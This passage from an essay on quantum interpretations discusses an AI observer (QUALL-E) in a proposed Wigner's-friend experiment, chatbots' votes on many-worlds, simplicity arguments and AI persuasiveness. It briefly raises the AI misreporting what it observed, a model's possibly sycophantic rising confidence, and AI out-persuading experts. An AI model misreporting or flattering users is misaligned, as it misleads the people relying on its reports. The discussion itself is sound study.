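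QUALL-E might also misreport what it saw. Occasional mistakes are tolerable. If Alice's record differs from what QUALL-E observed in at most a fraction ε of the runs in which she asks, each of those mistakes changes a product of results by 2. Two of the four averages come from such runs, so the limit becomes

S ≤ 2 + 4ε

With 5% errors, S would have to exceed 2.2. With more than about 21%, even a perfect quantum result of 2.83 would be too low to pass the test. ε is hard to measure when nobody else can see the thought. Wiseman and colleagues propose treating QUALL-E like a human experimenter and repeating the experiment with several AIs. This would help against one dishonest AI, but less against copies of the same model, which could all misreport in the same way.

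### What erasing the memory removes

In the runs that Alice reverses, no evidence remains that QUALL-E had a thought. It cannot report the thought afterwards, and its message no longer exists. A critic could object that these are the runs where such evidence matters most.

S does not depend on that evidence, because it uses only the results that Alice and Bob record. QUALL-E's thought matters when someone draws a conclusion from S. Alice chooses at random whether to ask QUALL-E or reverse the run, and she chooses too late to affect what it thinks. Whenever she asks, it reports one definite value. If its thoughts are absolutely real, it must also have had a definite thought in the runs she reversed. Anyone who denies this must give up one of the metaphysical assumptions. Proponents of many-worlds do so by saying that both thoughts occurred in every run, each in its own branch.

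The erasure rules out the direct proof that Deutsch wanted. A second quantum computer might check whether QUALL-E had one of the two thoughts, without learning which one. But anyone relying on that check would have to trust the quantum description of QUALL-E, which the experiment is supposed to test.

QUALL-E could not notice the erasure either. Baumann and Brukner show in *Wigner's friend's memory and the no-signaling principle* (2023) that if a friend could notice such a change in her memory, this would conflict with the rule against faster-than-light signals. QUALL-E might object to losing a second of its life, or fear that the reversal would destroy it and create a replacement. Wiseman and colleagues therefore require its consent and the approval of an ethics committee. They suggest it may also need the right to stop Alice from reversing any particular run, although the experiment would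 fail if QUALL-E used that right often.

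## Asking an AI which interpretation is right

Even a successful experiment with QUALL-E would not rule out Bohmian mechanics, many-worlds or QBism. Someone might therefore skip the experiment and ask a capable AI which interpretation is right. The AI could give a clear answer and good reasons for it, but those reasons would be the reader's only basis for judging the answer.

### What current models answer

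The most useful public record comes from Opper, a software company. In its *AI Roundtable Debate*, six models choose from a fixed list of answers, read one another's reasons and vote again. The list in one debate included "agnostic / undecided". In another, Opper asked the same six models which interpretation is "best" and offered "other" instead. An arrow in the table shows that a model changed its vote after the discussion.

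| Model | "Agnostic / undecided" on the list | Asked which is "best" |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | many-worlds | many-worlds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | agnostic | many-worlds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | agnostic | many-worlds |
| Kimi K2.5 | many-worlds → agnostic | many-worlds |
| Sonar Pro | agnostic | other → many-worlds |
| GPT-5.4 | agnostic | shut up and calculate → other |

Five of the six models ended up agnostic in the debate that offered that option, and five ended up favouring many-worlds in the debate that asked for the best interpretation. Claude and Gemini gave different answers in the two debates even before any discussion, and they also reversed their arguments. Gemini objected to the "immense ontological bloat" of many-worlds when the agnostic option was available, but called the same objection a profound misunderstanding when asked for the best interpretation. Kimi and Sonar Pro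 each began with similar views in both debates and switched once, to the majority's side.

In a third version of the question, Opper recorded a many-worlds vote from Gemini. Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, which offered more options, recorded one from Claude. So models may lean towards many-worlds when they have to choose. But each result comes from a single debate or poll, and repeating it might change some votes. The models are also several releases old, and they could see each other's answers before the final vote.

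In *Grok 3 is 98% confident in many-worlds*, a post to an online discussion group, a user describes giving Grok one argument after another while its confidence in many-worlds rose. The user thought Grok was reasoning like a true Bayesian, adjusting its belief correctly to each new piece of evidence. But sycophancy would look much the same, and the user had chosen which arguments Grok saw.

### What physicists answer

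In 2025, for the centenary of quantum mechanics, Nature asked physicists which interpretation they favoured. It contacted 15,582 and 1,101 replied, according to Gizmodo's *After 100 Years of Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can’t Agree on Anything*. Copenhagen was the most common answer with 36%, followed by epistemic views with 17% and many-worlds with 15%, according to Slashdot's *Physicists Disagree Wildly on What Quantum Mechanics Says About Reality*. Because only 7% responded, the results may overrepresent physicists who care about the question.

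According to Nature's article, as reprinted by Portside, only 24% of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct, while others called it adequate or a useful tool. Some who chose the same interpretation gave conflicting answers to follow-up questions. Respondents split 45% to 45% on whether there is a boundary between the quantum and classical worlds.

The *Big Mysteries Survey* (2026), a larger poll of 1,675 people, had a similar result, with 35.7% choosing Copenhagen and 11% choosing many-worlds, which ranked behind both "no opinion" and "other". Opinion has not obviously converged over the decades either. *Notes on Crowther and the "Interpretation" of Quantum Mechanics* (2025) describes an informal vote at a 1997 workshop, in which 13 people chose Copenhagen, eight chose many-worlds and 18 chose nothing or were undecided. These samples differ too much to reveal a small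 trend, but no interpretation won a majority in any of them.

None of the six models ended either debate favoring Copenhagen or collapse, so they are not just repeating the most common view among physicists. However, their agnostic answers fit the physicists' low confidence.

### Where a model's preference comes from

One likely source is the training text. Physicists who use the Copenhagen approach at work have little reason to write about it, while defenders of many-worlds have written books and long online arguments. That text may therefore contain far more advocacy for many-worlds than the view's share of physicists would suggest. Nobody has tested this explanation, but models agree on other disputed questions too. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports that seven models from different companies gave the same answers to Newcomb's problem and the Sleeping Beauty problem,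 two puzzles about rational choice and probability that still divide philosophers. Its author suggests training text as one reason and warns that the wording of the prompt may have affected the answers.

Later tuning can also change what a model says it believes, even when the facts have not changed. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models two questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's beliefs about the world. The models described the world as less good, safe, enticing and alive than people do. To find out why, the researchers compared Llama 3.1 70B before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The untuned version scored within the human range on "good", "safe" and "alive", and the tuned version scored below it.

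Prompts also affected the models' answers. The instruction "You are a philosopher" moved the models towards the view that reality is spiritual. A 171-word prompt based on contemplative ideas shifted more than half of the positions in the second questionnaire and made the models more likely to endorse determinism. This is a concern for quantum mechanics because its interpretations differ on determinism. Many-worlds and Bohm's theory are deterministic, while collapse theories are not. The questionnaires did not cover interpretations, so the study shows only that tuning and prompts can move beliefs of this general type.

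Lopez-Sola and colleagues do not treat their eight models as independent samples, because the models share training data and methods. A researcher could test whether a preference is stable by shuffling the options, repeating the question thousands of times and comparing tuned models with untuned ones. Even a stable preference, however, could come from the training text.

### Could simplicity decide?

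A model's argument for many-worlds might be sound regardless of where the model learned it. Scientists reject some theories without an experiment. Wallace points out that someone could treat dinosaurs as mere theoretical constructs for making sense of fossils. No fossil would contradict this view, but palaeontologists reasonably ignore it. Perhaps reasoning alone can rule out most interpretations in the same way.

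Solomonoff induction, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, makes the preference for simple theories exact. Write everything an observer has recorded as a string of 0s and 1s. Take every computer program, in some fixed language, whose output begins with that string, and give a program of length L bits the weight

2⁻ᴸ

The procedure predicts the next bit by comparing the total weight of the programs that continue with 0 to the total weight of those that continue with 1. If only two programs fitted the data, one of 10 bits and one of 13, the shorter would have eight times the weight and its prediction would get a probability of 8/9. No computer can carry out the full procedure, because no general method can determine whether a program will ever print the required string. Its supporters treat it as an ideal that real reasoning should approximate.

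Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, has long defended many-worlds on grounds of simplicity. In terms of program length, the argument goes as follows:

1. Every serious rival needs the Schrödinger equation, or something very like it, to account for interference.
2. A collapse program also needs a rule for when collapse happens, and a record of which outcome came up each time. A Bohmian program needs a law for the particles and their starting positions.
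3. A many-worlds program needs only the equation and the starting state. The extra worlds cost nothing, because the weight depends on the length of the program and not on how much it computes. For comparison, a program that prints every whole number is much shorter than one that prints a particular number with a million random digits.
4. Each additional bit halves a program's weight. If the rivals' additions took just 100 bits, many-worlds would be favoured by a factor of about 10³⁰.

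The problem is in the third step. Solomonoff induction scores a program on whether it prints what one observer recorded, and a simulation of the whole wave function contains every possible record. Suppose the observer has measured 1,000 qubits, each with an equal chance of giving 0 or 1. The wave function then contains 2¹⁰⁰⁰ branches with different results, and the simulation needs 1,000 more bits to pick out the observer's branch. A collapse program needs the same 1,000 bits to list its random outcomes, so the simulation loses the advantage of not needing that list.

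Let S be the length of the code for the Schrödinger equation and the starting state, and C the length of the collapse rule. Let R be the length of the code that finds an observer in the wave function and reads the record, and R′ the length of the code that does the same job when only one outcome survives. The totals are

many-worlds: S + R + 1,000

collapse: S + C + R′ + 1,000

The many-worlds program is shorter only if its code for locating the observer (R) is shorter than the collapse rule (C) and the collapse program's own code for locating the observer (R′) combined. Supporters of many-worlds can argue that every theory has to locate the observer, so R and R′ are about equal and many-worlds is shorter by about C bits. But a wave function can be divided into parts in many ways, and R has to specify which division corresponds to experience. It also has to give likely branches shorter labels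 than unlikely ones, in line with the Born rule, which sets the probability of each term equal to its squared size. In the collapse program, the collapse rule already provides much of this information. It isn't known which program is shorter, because nobody has written them out in full.

The comparison also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes each length by a limited amount, and if two theories make different predictions, enough data will eventually outweigh that change. Empirically equivalent theories assign the same probabilities to all possible data, so no amount of data can outweigh it. The argument for many-worlds therefore holds only if the gap in length is large in every reasonable language.

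### An agent that only predicts

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI agents, starts from similar ideas and arrives at something like the Copenhagen interpretation. She suggests turning the philosophical question into a question about how to design an AI. An agent whose goals depend only on its own actions and observations needs a function that gives the probability of each possible next observation, given everything it has observed so far. The natural way to get this function from quantum mechanics is to treat each observation as a measurement, collapse the state of the environment to match the result, and calculate the next probabilities from the collapsed state.

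A defender of many-worlds will ask what happened to the other branches. Kosoy answers that the question has no meaning for this agent. The agent remembers everything it observes, so branches in which it remembers different results will never interfere during its lifetime, and nothing in them can affect what it sees. Someone could make them interfere by erasing the agent's memory, as in the proposed experiment with QUALL-E, but Kosoy counts that as destroying the agent, because its method of reasoning assumes its memories are intact.

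She makes an exception for agents that care about things outside themselves. If an agent is designed to protect certain people, its model has to represent them as well as its own future observations. Even then, she thinks a quark exists only in the sense that it is part of a useful model.

The argument shows that an agent can predict its observations without believing in other branches, but not that those branches don't exist, unless one already accepts that a theory is only a tool for prediction. By the same reasoning, an agent could drop a distant galaxy from its model once the galaxy's light stopped arriving for good, but few astronomers would conclude that the galaxy no longer existed.

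### Whether the question has an answer

Scott Aaronson, in *Interpretive cards*, traces the disagreement to whether people want a theory to describe an objective state of the universe or only to help them organize their experiences. He thinks many-worlds is clearly the best interpretation "as long as we leave ourselves out of the picture". But he warns that always preferring the simplest mathematics leads beyond many-worlds to Max Tegmark's proposal that every mathematical structure exists. That proposal is simpler still, and it accounts even less for why we observe this particular world.

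Aaronson considers it conceivable that superintelligent AIs will still argue about the interpretation of quantum mechanics. He can imagine only the discovery of a deeper theory settling the debate, by completely changing its terms. For example, if such a theory replaced the wave function, asking whether the wave function collapses might be like asking how much phlogiston weighs, the substance that chemists once thought burning released.

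He also asked students for their favourite interpretation in an optional question on his undergraduate quantum information exam. He found no correlation between their choice and their score, except that students who rejected every interpretation, or called the question meaningless or unimportant, did noticeably better. Results from one class are weak evidence, but they don't support the idea that an AI's excellent record on calculations makes its choice of interpretation more reliable.

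In *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, Wallace (2026) argues that the question of which interpretation is right already has an answer. He first argues that interference rules out the idea that a quantum state only expresses ignorance of a particle's true position and momentum. The state might instead be a guide to what experimenters should expect, without describing what is there. Wallace objects that someone must then explain what makes a piece of equipment a device for measuring position. The obvious explanation is that its reading depends on where the atom is, but on this view quantum mechanics doesn't describe where the atom is.

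Early quantum physicists could escape this circle by describing their equipment with classical physics. Wallace thinks this is no longer possible. Quantum theory now deals with properties such as spin, which have no proper classical counterpart, and experimenters rely on lasers, which work on quantum principles. He concludes that the quantum state must represent the world itself. If the Schrödinger equation also applies to large objects, then a superposition of two pointer readings represents two pointers, and many-worlds follows.

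Wallace says that the remaining rivals, which change the physics, cannot in their existing forms reproduce everything that quantum mechanics currently predicts. By contrast, most participants assume that all the interpretations are empirically equivalent, and most of the models in Opper's debates treated them that way too. If Wallace is right, we are not choosing between equally successful theories, because only one accounts for the full evidence.

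Wallace's argument is the strongest case for giving an answer now, partly because other people can check some of it. A Bohmian who built a version of the whole Standard Model and recovered its predictions would remove Wallace's main objection to Bohm's theory. The lack of such a version counts against the rivals to many-worlds, but it may also reflect how few people have tried to build one. The rest of Wallace's case depends on whether probability makes sense in many-worlds, and on his view that a theory should describe the world, which Kosoy disputes.

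### Contributions that people could check

An AI could contribute to this debate without settling it, for example by building the missing Bohmian theory or by proving that no such theory can exist under stated conditions.

It could expose a hidden assumption, as Bell did with von Neumann's theorem. Derivations of the Born rule within many-worlds are a good place to look. A common strategy begins with two branches of equal size. Swapping them leaves the situation unchanged in every way that matters, so they should be equally probable. Now suppose that the squared sizes are 1/3 for outcome 0 and 2/3 for outcome 1. Let something in the environment split the second branch into two equal parts:

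1/3, 2/3 → 1/3, 1/3, 1/3

All three branches now have the same size, so each gets a probability of 1/3. Outcome 1 occurs in two of them, which gives it 2/3, as the Born rule requires.

The derivation assumes that splitting one branch leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Someone who counts branches would disagree, giving outcome 0 a probability of 1/2 before the split and 1/3 after. Defenders of the derivation have arguments against counting branches, and critics reply that those arguments are circular. An AI could write the whole derivation in Lean, where it would have to state every assumption, and then show which ones the result doesn't need. A reader could accept the proof and still reject many-worlds.

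Another open question, raised by Aaronson, is why anyone should believe Bohm's law of particle motion when a thousand others might give the same predictions. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied on Aaronson's blog that the law is by far the simplest choice and that physicists have derived it in about ten ways. Whether a given set of conditions allows only one law is a mathematical question, and finding a second law that meets them would settle it.

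A proof of equivalence could shorten the list of interpretations. Aaronson suspects that dozens of them differ from the main ones mostly in wording. To confirm this in a particular case, an AI would have to translate every statement of one view into the other and back without losing anything. The proof would also have to cover what exists according to each view, so showing that they make the same predictions would not be enough.

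New no-go theorems can rule out combinations of beliefs, as the Local Friendliness theorem does, and people can check their proofs line by line. The most valuable contribution would be a test that nobody had noticed. In *The Zen Anti-Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, Aaronson calls interpretations crutches, but he credits Bohm's theory with leading Bell to his inequality. An AI that took an unpopular interpretation seriously might find another such test, and physicists could run it regardless of what the AI believed.

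### When the argument is convincing

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) gives a reason to be wary of judging an AI's overall case by how convincing it is. In four experiments with plans registered in advance, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, AI systems competed against laypeople, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even though the experts could choose their issues and research them beforehand, had hours of structured practice and could win bonuses of £1,000.

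Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* describes a tool that let expert persuaders practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at key moments. Even after this coaching, they could match an AI only when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. In the final experiment, AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

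Hackenburg and colleagues trace the advantage to how quickly an AI can produce large amounts of information. In a debate about interpretations, that would mean dozens of references to theorems, derivations and historical episodes, more than a reader could check during the conversation. The participants were not physicists judging technical arguments, and specialists may be harder to persuade. But specialists in this field still disagree after decades of reading one another's best arguments, so they have no agreed way to tell which of those arguments should have convinced them.

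In most subjects, evidence from outside the conversation eventually exposes a persuasive mistake. If an engineer accepts a bad argument about a bridge, the bridge may crack. But someone who accepts a bad argument for many-worlds or QBism will keep making the same correct predictions as before, so no failed prediction will reveal the mistake.

A reader could test how much an AI's persuasiveness depends on the side it takes by randomly assigning physicists to hear it argue for either many-worlds or Bohmian mechanics. If it converts about as many people either way, being converted is almost no evidence of which interpretation is right. Opper's two debates were an accidental version of this test, with models as the audience. In one, Kimi K2.5 gave up many-worlds and credited Claude Opus 4.6 with changing its mind. In the other, according to Opper's summary, Claude convinced Sonar Pro to adopt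 many-worlds.
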